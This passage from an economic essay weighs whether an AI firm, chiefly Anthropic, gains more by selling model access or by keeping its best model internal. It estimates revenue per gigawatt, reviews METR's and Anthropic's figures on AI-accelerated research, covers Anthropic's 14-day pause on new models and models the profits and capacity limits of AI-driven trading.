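where c is the cost of a gigawatt-year and m is the gross margin. At a cost of $13 billion and a margin of 70%, this gives $43 billion. At a margin of 60%, it gives only $33 billion, so the result depends heavily on a number that outsiders can only estimate.

Anthropic's prospectus allows a better check. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the amended version gives revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter of 2026, slightly more than the earlier figure. Sacra puts computing and infrastructure costs at $9.86 billion, but warns that this covers more than serving customers. At these rates, a full year would bring $67.8 billion of revenue and $39.5 billion of computing costs.

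At $13 billion per gigawatt-year, $39.5 billion pays for about three gigawatts, which is plausible. Epoch AI cites an internal OpenAI memo that put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and outside forecasts that it will reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. If capacity grew at a steady percentage rate between those points, Anthropic would have 3.1 to 3.5 gigawatts in mid-August 2026.

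The revenue from each gigawatt-year sold then depends on how much of the capacity serves customers:

| Share of capacity serving customers | Gigawatts serving customers | Revenue per gigawatt-year sold | Left after paying for the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.2 | $56 billion | $43 billion |
| 50% | 1.5 | $45 billion | $32 billion |
| 67% | 2.0 | $34 billion | $21 billion |
| 100% | 3.0 | $22 billion | $9 billion |

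The 40% row assumes that the 2025 split still holds, which is doubtful. Parekh (2026) shows in *AI* that Anthropic's computing costs fell from $2.51 per dollar of revenue in early 2025 to 48 cents in the second quarter of 2026. They rose to 58 cents in the third. If the gross margin was 70%, serving customers took 30 of those 58 cents, or about half. If it was 60%, serving them took 40 cents, or about two thirds. A reasonable range is therefore $34 billion to $45 billion per gigawatt-year sold, with the reader's estimate near the top.

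Peterson (2026) used token prices instead in *Anthropic*, an investment note published before the prospectus. He assumed that Anthropic would average two gigawatts in 2026, run them at 60% utilisation and sell half the capacity at $1.75 per million tokens. This gave revenue of $45 billion from the one gigawatt sold. The agreement with the earlier estimate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Peterson also assumed that customers get half the capacity.

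The price of computing adds more uncertainty. About $5 billion of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill, roughly half, was for short-term capacity, which according to the prospectus costs "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts. If the long contracts cost $12 billion per gigawatt-year and the short ones $20 billion, Anthropic had only about 2.6 gigawatts. If half of that served customers, each gigawatt-year sold would have brought in about $52 billion.

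Anthropic also doesn't keep all of this revenue. When a customer buys Claude through a partner's cloud, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and then pays the partner a share. OpenAI counts only its own share, as You and Bye (2026) explain in *An update on AI's most important number*, so the same calculation for OpenAI would not give a comparable figure.

### What an internal project would have to earn

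An internal project that takes one gigawatt of computing capacity from customers for a year has to earn about $34 billion to $45 billion to match average sales. That is the amount left after paying for the project's own staff, laboratories and capital, but before any charge for the chips, which cost the same either way. The firm can subtract from this amount any costs it avoids by not selling, such as customer support and payments to cloud partners.

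To match what it earns from customers, a gigawatt used internally would have to bring in $34 to 45 billion a year, about a fifth of the $200 billion that Abramovitch gives as the yearly net revenue of the whole trading industry. But few projects need a whole gigawatt. One that needs ten megawatts has to bring in only $340 to 450 million a year, and a good trading strategy or a useful set of experiments might bring in that much. It is harder to find enough such projects to occupy the one and a half to two gigawatts that now serve customers. To replace its sales, Anthropic's internal projects would have to bring in about $68 billion a year on top of whatever its research already achieves.

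Average revenue probably overstates the cost of moving the first few chips to internal use. A large seller has to cut its prices to sell more capacity, and existing customers get the lower price too. Suppose Anthropic served customers with 1.5 gigawatts and had to cut prices by 5% to sell 10% more. Its revenue would rise by only 4.5%, or about $20 billion per extra gigawatt-year. If it instead moved a small amount of capacity to internal use, its revenue would fall at about the same rate. But as it moved more, it would have to turn down customers willing to pay more and more, so the last gigawatt would be the most expensive to keep.

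Anthropic has paid a large premium for short-term computing capacity, which suggests that extra capacity is worth much more to it than the usual cost of $12 to 15 billion per gigawatt-year, though it may be accepting a poor return for a while to avoid losing customers. If it could rent unlimited capacity at a fixed price, an internal project would only have to earn the rent, because the firm could rent more chips and keep serving all its customers. Peterson puts recent rental deals at about $16 billion per gigawatt-year, but in a shortage a firm can't count on finding more at that price.

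If a firm has few customers for its own model, internal use of its chips doesn't have to earn as much to be worthwhile. The AI firm xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent one of its data centres and part of another to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Internal use of those chips only had to earn more than that rent, and apparently nothing xAI had in mind did. The firm with the best model has the most to gain from exclusivity, but it can also charge customers far more than the rental price of its chips, so its internal use has to earn the most.

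### What happens when prices fall

One objection is that the advantage of selling access will not last. The price should fall as data centres fill up with new chips, which would make internal use look better by comparison. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts already cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026.

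So far, demand has absorbed the new supply. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.4 billion despite those cuts, and Mantell and Stewart reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. A lower price per token also doesn't necessarily reduce revenue per chip. Peterson considers a future in which the price falls from $1.75 to $1 per million tokens, Anthropic has seven gigawatts, and revenue exceeds $200 billion a year. If half the capacity still goes to customers, each gigawatt sold brings in $57 billion instead of $45 billion, which requires each gigawatt to produce about 2.2 times as many tokens.

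Peterson's scenario answers only part of the objection, because better chips would help internal projects too. The same gigawatt would give the firm's researchers 2.2 times as many tokens, and the firm would give up 43% less income on each one. Some projects that weren't worth running at $1.75 per million tokens would be worth running at $1. The objection is therefore right that falling prices should lead the firm to use its models more internally.

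If the price of computing capacity fell, the firm would start more internal projects, beginning with the best ones it had previously rejected, until the next project would earn no more than selling the capacity at the new price. It would sell the rest of its capacity as before. Lower prices should also lead everyone else to use more capacity, so falling prices alone are unlikely to push the firm into keeping everything.

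Internal use would be most attractive during a glut of computing capacity. If a firm had signed long contracts for chips and demand then fell short, it would have to pay for capacity that it could not sell or rent out at a good price, so the opportunity cost of using that capacity itself would be very low. But the firm would be using its models internally because it had run out of better-paying customers, and its rivals would have cheap capacity too.

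## Using the models to speed the firm's own research

AI firms already use much of their computing capacity for research, and a model that can do part of that research gives them a reason to use more. Each model could help build the next one, so a firm that moved its chips from serving customers to research for a year might end the year much further ahead of its rivals.

### From faster research to a longer lead

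The firm's current model can help a researcher test, for example, whether a model learns more from a different mix of training data. It can write the code, start the run, fix whatever breaks and analyse the results. It can also propose its own experiment designs. One Anthropic researcher told METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but that they now try far more ideas (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

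When an experiment succeeds, the firm can get more capability from the same amount of training. With enough of these improvements, its next model arrives sooner and helps with the next round of research, a loop AI researchers call recursive self-improvement. If rivals haven't sped up as much, the firm's lead grows. People still direct the work, and METR understood in late 2026 that AI could not yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. However, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

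Using the models to speed research can lengthen the firm's lead, but a longer lead earns nothing until the firm sells, trades or produces something with it. Research can increase what the firm later earns from those activities, but a firm that used its models only for research would have better and better models and no income.

The exception is research that cuts the firm's own costs. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses Gemini models to propose and revise algorithms, and automatic tests to pick the best ones. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that one of these algorithms had been assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres for over a year, recovering an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing capacity. Google measured this saving in operation, so it is firmer evidence than a survey of how productive people feel.

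The same percentage saving would free about 21 megawatts at a firm with Anthropic's three gigawatts. That capacity is worth around $270 million a year at its usual cost, or $700 to $950 million if customers buy it at the rates estimated earlier. The saving is worthwhile but tiny compared with Anthropic's sales, and the firm earns the most from it by selling the freed capacity.

### How quickly a lead can grow

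Let L be the firm's lead in months, and suppose its research runs s times as fast as its rivals'. Over t months the rivals make t months of progress and the firm makes st, so its lead becomes

L + (s − 1)t.

A firm that starts three months ahead of a rival and works 1.3 times as fast gains 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months over a year, which extends its lead to 6.6 months.

A firm that gave up a year of sales to speed its own research would lose about $68 billion at Anthropic's third-quarter rate, or about $19 billion for each month added to its lead. The cost would probably be higher for a firm whose sales are still growing, and some customers would not come back.

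The result depends on s staying the same all year and rivals keeping to their old pace. Each case in the table starts with a gap that rivals would need three months to close at that pace.

| Speed of research, compared with the old pace | Lead after 12 months |
|---|---|
| Firm 1.3 times as fast, rivals unchanged | 6.6 months |
| Firm 1.3, then 1.5, then 1.7 times as fast, with a new model every four months, rivals unchanged | 9 months |
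| Firm 1.3 times as fast, rivals 1.2 times | 3.5 months |
| Firm and rivals both twice as fast | 1.5 months |

If each model speeds up research more than the last, the lead grows faster and faster, and most of the gain comes late in the year. If rivals speed up too, most of the gain disappears. In the third case the firm's lead equals 4.2 months of research at the old pace, but its rivals can now do that research in 3.5 months.

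In the last case, nobody has caught up with the firm, but it has only half as long to use each advance before others have it. Faster research across the industry therefore makes it harder to profit from using a private model in slow businesses, such as drug development, unless the firm can secure a patent or some other lasting gain early.

### What Anthropic's own figures measure

In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a paper by its employees Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. According to The Next Web's account of the paper, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's production codebase in May, up from low single digits when Claude Code launched in February 2025. The typical engineer was also merging about eight times as much code per quarter as before. Accounts of the paper differ on the baseline for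 that comparison, which is 2024 in The Next Web, the period before 2025 in Fortune (2026), and 2021 to 2025 in VibeCodeHQ.

When engineers merge eight times as much code, research speeds up by less than a factor of eight. Claude may write longer programs than people do, and engineers may now write tools they would once have done without. Coding is also only part of the job. If it took 40% of a researcher's time and became eight times as fast, the same work would take 65% as long as before, so research would speed up by a factor of about 1.5. In a real case, AlphaEvolve made one operation in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut the total training time by 1%.

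Favaro and Clark also reported a March 2026 poll in which 130 employees estimated how much more they produced with Anthropic's most capable model. The median answer was about four times as much. The poll at least covered output in general, but the employees had to guess what they would have achieved without the model. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) concluded that the results provided little evidence about risk. It objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noted from its own research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. The March poll's sample of 130 is reasonable for one company, but a larger sample doesn't make each employee's estimate more accurate.

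By October, employees voting with emoji in informal Slack polls put the speed-up at about 12 times on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence, according to Brinsa. Employees may well do some tasks 12 times as fast and still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

### METR's estimate

The most thorough outside estimate is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try the unreleased models themselves. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

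METR tracked Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, on an index that combines scores from many tests. After October 2025 the scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. After weighing non-public evidence, most of the team estimated about twice the old rate, and said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

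METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, and one researcher thought hiring was the biggest cause. These findings concern tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, and messier work may not have improved as quickly.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely largely on METR's judgement. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. If so, it is already guarding some of the value of its internal use while it sells the models.

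Other estimates from 2026 are mostly lower. Anthropic said publicly in August that the speed-up had not reached a factor of two, though it put the figure just below two in a private version of the same report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a September estimate of at least 1.5, and notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic's research has probably become at least 1.5 times as fast, and a doubling is plausible.

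These figures compare Anthropic with its own past, not with its rivals, so none of them is the s in the formula. If Anthropic had worked 1.9 times as fast for a year while its rivals kept to their old pace, its lead would have grown by nearly 11 months. But the leading firms were still nearly tied on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, and Mowshowitz describes a period in the third quarter when Anthropic's models did poorly against the competition.

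Anthropic may have been further ahead with its private models, but its rivals have private models too and most likely sped up by a similar amount. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI has begun to help build its successors across the industry. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case some of the later speed-up was catching up. On either explanation, s has been much closer to 1 than to 1.9.

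### Whether computing capacity limits the gain

Faster coding produces more experiments to run, and each needs chips. O’Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, argues that researchers can now write and debug an experiment in hours, but still have to wait for computing time, power and clean data to find out whether the idea works. On this view, faster coding mostly lengthens the queue for those resources. The analyst Holger Mueller similarly said in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) that the shortage of training capacity would make it hard for AI to expand its own abilities.

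METR, however, found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic redacted the details of METR's analysis too.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because computing capacity can slow research down without stopping it. A model's capability depends on how much computing goes into its training and how efficiently the firm uses it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if only efficiency has sped up, it must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty.

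Improving efficiency takes both research labour and computing capacity for experiments. If the two matter equally and capacity hasn't changed, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the increase Anthropic now needs at roughly 10 times. On this account, a tenfold increase in research labour only doubles progress largely because computing capacity is limited. Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12 that employees report, but both numbers are too rough for the match to be strong evidence.

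The disagreement is over how far labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Let A be research labour and C the computing capacity for experiments, each relative to its starting level. In Cotra's model, the speed of efficiency research is √(AC), so more labour always helps, but with diminishing returns. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, a formula such as 2/(1/A + 1/C) fits better, and the speed never exceeds 2C, however much labour the firm adds.

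| Research labour, A | Experiment capacity, C | Speed if labour is a fair substitute | Speed if it is a poor substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

METR's central estimate, a doubling of overall progress, counts against a limit this low. It requires efficiency to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, but the poor-substitute formula never gives more than 2 without extra chips. METR's lower figure of 1.4 requires efficiency to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which fits under the limit. The public evidence doesn't rule out either case. AI can also raise the limit, by writing code so that each experiment needs less compute or by picking the experiments most worth running.

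If the sceptics are right that computing capacity limits how much AI labour can speed up research, a firm has more reason to move chips from serving customers to its own research. In the table, when labour is at 10, doubling capacity raises the speed of research by 83% if labour is a poor substitute for capacity and by 41% if it is a fair one. A firm that expects no bottleneck has little reason to take chips from customers.

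### "Closing the loop" and the 14-day wait

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as being to "close the loop". Cotra reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has already crossed it.

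Some scepticism is reasonable, because a company about to sell shares gains from sounding far ahead. The analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE in June that Anthropic's productivity gains were probably real, but that its talk of self-improvement was a calculated pitch to investors. Even taken at face value, the plan doesn't support relying on internal use alone, because the research is meant to protect a business that sells access to its models, by keeping them good enough to sell.

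In November 2026 Anthropic announced that, for the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the commitment and finds it hopelessly inadequate. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic calls the restriction an experiment and that Amodei wants the law to require more than 60 days.

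Suppose a new model would raise the firm's speed from 1.3 to 1.5 times that of its rivals. By the lead formula, the firm would lose less than three days of lead by going without the model for two weeks. The loss would be larger if research compounds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that waiting this long for every model would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

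Lifland's model also suggests that using the newest AI model matters more to research than starting the next training run on time. Anthropic has postponed its next large run by at least six weeks while smaller research continues. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

Anthropic accepted these costs for safety, as it did when it paused general release of new frontier models that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the company has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Its choices are therefore an unreliable guide to what would earn a firm the most.

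### Researching and selling at the same time

Anthropic's research sped up while the company was selling access on a huge scale, so a firm can get most of the gain from faster research without giving up its customers. Only the extra benefit of giving them up counts in favour of internal use alone. That benefit would have to be faster research, using the chips that had served customers, or better protection, because the model would be harder to copy.

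As a rough estimate from Cotra's model, if half of Anthropic's capacity serves customers, moving all of it to research would double the capacity for experiments and make efficiency research 1.41 times as fast. On Cotra's assumptions, efficiency now accounts for between three quarters and five sixths of overall progress, so overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. If the firm had kept pace with its rivals while selling, its lead would then grow from 3 months to 6.6 over the year, as in the first row of the earlier table. If two thirds of the capacity serves customers, overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast and the lead would reach 10.2 months.

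These figures could be too low, because some of the chips could run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. They could also be too high, because the boost fades as ideas get harder to find, and because some of the capacity a firm sells through other companies' clouds can't be moved to research. Larger final training runs would add little to the case for taking customers' chips, because these runs use so little of a firm's research computing that the firm could make room for them by cutting back on experiments.

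With a factor of 1.3, the firm gives up $68 billion in sales for 3.6 months of extra lead. If the extra lead lasted for two years afterwards, it would have to raise the firm's income by $34 billion a year, half of Anthropic's current revenue, to make up for the lost sales. A firm that went back to selling might earn some of that by charging more, but one that never sold would have to earn all of it through other businesses.

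Sales also pay for research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, points out that more revenue pays for more computing capacity, which keeps the cycle going. On the earlier estimates, a gigawatt-year sold to customers brings in $34 to $45 billion and costs about $13 billion. Before other expenses, that leaves enough to buy another 1.6 to 2.5 gigawatt-years, or 1 to 1.6 at the higher prices of short-term capacity. A firm that moves a gigawatt from customers to research therefore has more research chips today but probably fewer next year. The trade makes sense only if the firm can't buy chips quickly at a reasonable price, if waiting until next year would be too late, or if investors will replace the lost revenue.

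Copying could still tip the balance. The formula L + (s − 1)t lets a lead grow for ever, but rivals who are behind can learn from the leader. Suppose that copying closes a fraction k of the gap each month, on top of the rivals' own research. The lead then settles at

(s − 1)/k

months, where its growth from faster research equals its loss from copying. With s at 1.3 and k at 10%, it stays at three months however long the firm keeps up its pace. If withholding the model halved k to 5%, the lead would rise towards six months and reach about 4.4 after a year.

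Halving the rate of copying adds about 1.4 months in the first year, which is a poor return on $68 billion. A firm that sells might get much of the same protection from better defences, if Anthropic is right that its new methods stop most distillation. Withholding may not even halve that rate, because rivals can distil other firms' models and learn from published research.

The case for withdrawing from sales gets stronger if AI research becomes much faster. Suppose a firm was doing research at five times its rivals' pace while still serving customers, and could reach 6.5 times by moving the customers' chips to research. In three months it would add 4.5 months to its lead and lose about $17 billion in sales. Each extra month of lead would then cost less than $4 billion instead of $19 billion. This is close to Shulman's case for improving brain emulations before selling them. But the argument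 depends on the firm speeding up while its rivals do not, and so far they seem to have sped up together.

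## Trading financial markets

A firm that uses its best model only internally still has to make money from it, and trading looks like the quickest way. A trading business needs no factory or customers, and it can make a profit within days.

A better model could forecast prices more accurately from public information, such as news and company accounts, and could trade in thousands of small markets that aren't worth a person's time. An AI firm could also profit regardless of how well its model trades, because it knows what its own technology will soon do to other companies and could buy or sell their shares before anyone else finds out.

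### What the trading industry earns

Abramovitch, a former quantitative trader, expects language models to dominate some strategies, such as trading on press releases and earnings reports. In replies to readers, Abramovitch guessed that a leading AI firm could build a trading business in under a year and make $1 billion or more from it, after paying for staff and computing. The firm could hire for the skills it lacks, and many former quantitative traders already work at AI firms.

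Hedgeweek's *Quant hedge funds expand AI research investment* reports that Hudson River Trading has lost several employees to OpenAI and that researchers from Two Sigma have joined Anthropic. But former Google DeepMind scientists have also gone to Jump Trading and Citadel Securities, so trading firms have people who understand both fields too.

Abramovitch's figure of $200 billion for the industry's yearly net trading revenue is about right if it includes banks. Trading firms that don't belong to banks earned $114.4 billion in 2025, according to The TRADE's *NBLPs knock on the door, banks still own the house*. Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026), the research company behind the figures, reports that these firms' revenue grew 45% that year, which implies about $79 billion for 2024. It also reports that banks earned just under $132 billion in 2024 from market making, which means offering to buy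 and sell at any time and profiting from the difference between the two prices. Together, banks and these firms earned about $211 billion in 2024. An AI firm would struggle to win much of the banks' revenue, some of which comes from custom products and long relationships with corporate clients.

The largest trading firms earn amounts similar to a leading AI firm's sales:

| Firm | Period | Revenue |
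|---|---|---|
| Jane Street | 2025 | $39.6 billion |
| Jane Street | First quarter of 2026 | $16.1 billion |
| Hudson River Trading | Second quarter of 2026 | $11.4 billion |
| Citadel Securities | 2025 | $12.2 billion |
| Anthropic (sales, not trading) | Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion |

Jane Street's yearly figure comes from Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026), in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*, and its quarterly figure from Blockworks' *Trading toward AGI*. The Hudson River Trading figure comes from 东方财富网's *Hudson River Trading第二季度交易收入达到创纪录的114亿美元* (2026), and the Citadel Securities figure from Bloomberg's *Citadel Securities Nets Record $12 Billion Trading Haul* (2026).

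Trading firms keep far more of their revenue than AI firms do. Jane Street made a profit of $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, whereas Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter. But some of Jane Street's revenue comes from gains on long-term investments, and it was an early investor in Anthropic. Hedgeweek's *Non-bank trading firms surge* (2026) also reports that proprietary trading and investment, in which firms use their own money, grew fastest in 2025. These totals therefore overstate the reward for better forecasts.

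To replace its sales of about $68 billion a year, Anthropic would need a trading business 1.7 times the size of Jane Street in 2025, with revenue equal to about 60% of what all the non-bank firms earned that year. Abramovitch's $1 billion is about 1.5% of Anthropic's sales. It is also roughly what Anthropic earns by selling 22 to 29 megawatts of computing capacity, so a trading business that made $1 billion with less capacity would be well worth having, though it would be small compared with Anthropic's existing business.

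### What happens to an edge when others get it

How much a firm would lose by selling a trading advantage, or "edge", depends on how quickly the profit from it shrinks as more firms use it. In Abramovitch's example, the price of bitcoin differs by 1% between two exchanges, and a trader can make $1 million a year by buying on one and selling on the other. If a second trader finds the gap, competition narrows it to perhaps 0.5%, and the two share $500,000. Abramovitch generalises that the total value of an edge is inversely proportional to the number of firms that have it, so two firms would each earn a quarter of what one would earn alone.

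Economists have a standard model for testing this, from Albert Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985). In its one-period version, some traders know what a share is really worth, while others buy and sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price accordingly. If n traders have the same information, their total expected profit is

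σ_v σ_u √n / (n + 1)

where σ_v measures how uncertain everyone else is about the share's value and σ_u measures how much the uninformed traders typically trade. The table takes σ_v σ_u as 1 and compares the result with Abramovitch's rule:

| Informed traders | Total profit in Kyle's model | Total under Abramovitch's rule | Profit of each in Kyle's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
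| 2 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.001 |

A second informed trader reduces the traders' combined profit by only 6%. The price moves two thirds of the way to the true value instead of half, so the traders earn a third less on each share, but together they trade 41% more shares. In this model, Abramovitch's rule greatly exaggerates the damage from one competitor. But if an AI firm sold its trading advantage to 99 others, the combined profit would fall by 80%.

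The result changes when traders can trade repeatedly before the true value becomes public. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) models this case. A trader who alone knows the true value can trade slowly and hide their orders among those of uninformed traders. If two traders know it, each tries to trade before the other does, and the price quickly comes to reflect what they know. As trading becomes more frequent, their total profit shrinks towards zero. Abramovitch's rule understates the effect of competition here, because a single competitor can eliminate nearly all the profit.

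That extreme result requires both traders to know exactly the same thing. Douglas Foster and S. Viswanathan later found, in *Strategic Trading When Agents Forecast the Forecasts of Others* (1996), that traders compete less fiercely when their information differs. Trading firms that use the same model on different private data may therefore keep some of their profit. But if they give the same model the same news, their forecasts will be very similar.

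Trading is one of the few industries where an AI firm has a good reason not to sell its advantage, provided that rivals can't already make the same forecasts. Even then, as Abramovitch accepts, the firm could keep selling a model that lacks the abilities needed for trading.

### How much money a strategy can handle

Even a trader with no competitors can't make unlimited money from a good forecast, because buying a share pushes up its price. Traders often estimate this price impact with a square-root rule:

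price impact ≈ σ √(Q/V)

where σ is the share's typical daily price movement, Q is the size of the trade and V is the total value traded in a day.

Suppose a share typically moves 2% a day, $1 billion of it changes hands daily, and a model correctly predicts that it will rise by 0.5%. Buying $10 million worth costs about 0.2% in price impact, so the firm keeps 0.3%, or $30,000. It earns the most, about $46,000, by buying $28 million worth. At $62.5 million, the price impact cancels the whole 0.5% gain, so the profit is zero. That limit is called the strategy's capacity, and more capital doesn't raise it.

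A better forecast does raise it. If the firm always picks the best trade size, its profit grows with the cube of the price movement it can predict. The table assumes that the firm finds such a trade in each of 1,000 shares like this one on all 250 trading days of the year:

| Price movement the firm can predict | Best trade size | Profit per trade | Profit per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1.1 million | $370 | $93 million |
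| 0.25% | $6.9 million | $5,800 | $1.4 billion |
| 0.5% | $28 million | $46,000 | $12 billion |
| 1% | $111 million | $370,000 | $93 billion |

Doubling the accuracy of the forecasts, in this sense, makes the strategy eight times as profitable. This strengthens the case for internal use, because a modest lead over other traders could be worth a lot. But the firm would lose seven eighths of its profit if rivals' trading halved the movement the firm could predict.

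Abramovitch's $1 billion looks difficult but possible on these numbers. Matching Anthropic's sales isn't credible, because the firm would have to predict a daily movement in every share of about 0.9% beyond what the market already expects, nearly half of the typical daily movement. The example leaves out currencies, bonds and futures, which would add capacity, but it also leaves out fees and assumes an unusually large number of heavily traded shares.

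Small markets have the opposite problem, since each can absorb almost no trading. Abramovitch imagines 100 neglected markets in Chile with $10,000 of trading a day, where a model might make 1% of that volume for $20 worth of tokens. If both figures apply to each market, the profit is $80 per market per day, or $20,000 a year. To make $1 billion a year, the firm would need 50,000 such markets and would have to earn 1% on every dollar traded in them. It would also need a way to open accounts and settle trades in each place.

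A firm doesn't need the best model for this kind of work either. These markets are empty because human attention costs too much, and a cheap open model solves that problem nearly as well as the best one. The first firm to arrive might earn good money for a while, but its capability lead would do little to keep others out.

### Trading on the firm's own plans

Jack Hirshleifer described the remaining source of profit in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971). An inventor is the first to know that an invention is coming, and so can be the first to work out which prices it will change. Hirshleifer's example was Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds. Whitney earned little from the patent because others copied the machine, but he could have speculated in cotton or in land suitable for growing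 it.

In principle, a firm could give its invention away and still get rich by speculating on its effects. Such profits have no fixed relation to the invention's value to society, because much of the speculator's gain is someone else's loss. Hirshleifer concluded that economists shouldn't assume inventors earn too little, even where patents protect them badly.

Announcements by AI firms have moved other companies' share prices. In February 2026, IBM's shares plunged after Anthropic suggested that its models could modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language that many IBM customers still use. Shares in legal information companies such as Thomson Reuters also fell sharply that month, after Anthropic released a legal add-on for one of its products. Anyone who knew Anthropic's plans in advance could have profited by borrowing these shares, selling them and buying them back after the price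 fell (short selling).

Price impact limits this profit too. Suppose a launch will cut a software company's share price by 10%. The company is worth $100 billion, $2 billion of its shares change hands each day, and the price typically moves 2% a day. By the square-root rule, selling $500 million of shares costs 1%, and buying them back costs another 1%. The AI firm earns $40 million from a fall that costs the company's shareholders $10 billion. Twenty such trades a year would bring in $800 million, a little over 1% of Anthropic's sales.

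The firm could build larger positions over several weeks, but other traders would have more time to notice. The firm would also have to guess how the market will react, which is harder than knowing what the product does. Investors may have already expected the launch, or other news may push the price the other way.

US law doesn't generally stop a company from trading on its own secret plans. Insider trading usually requires a breach of duty, either to the shareholders of the company whose shares the trader buys or sells, or to whoever supplied the information. An AI firm normally owes no such duty to a software company it plans to compete with. But it would break the law by trading on a customer's or partner's confidential information, or by making misleading announcements to move a price. Its employees could break the law by trading on its plans for their own accounts. In 2024 a jury found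 the drug company executive Matthew Panuwat liable for using news of his employer's takeover to trade in a similar company. EU and UK rules can apply even without a breach of duty. A listed firm also faces limits on trading its own shares.

A more basic difficulty is that profiting from a fall in software shares conflicts with keeping the model internal. Software shares fall when investors expect customers to switch to an AI product. If the firm never offers one, investors have no such reason to sell. To profit this way, the firm would have to release the model or use it to make competing software.

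The firm would also have to give up secrecy. Hirshleifer pointed out that a speculator who has taken a position wants everyone to hear the news, because the price moves only once they do. Foreknowledge therefore brings some extra income to a firm that sells access, but very little to one that keeps quiet.

### How well models trade

The best evidence would be a long record of live trading with real costs, but nobody has published one for a frontier model. Abramovitch mentions an unconfirmed rumour that an AI firm is already trading with its own models. A firm with a profitable strategy would have strong reason to keep it secret, so the lack of public successes is only weak evidence that no firm has one.

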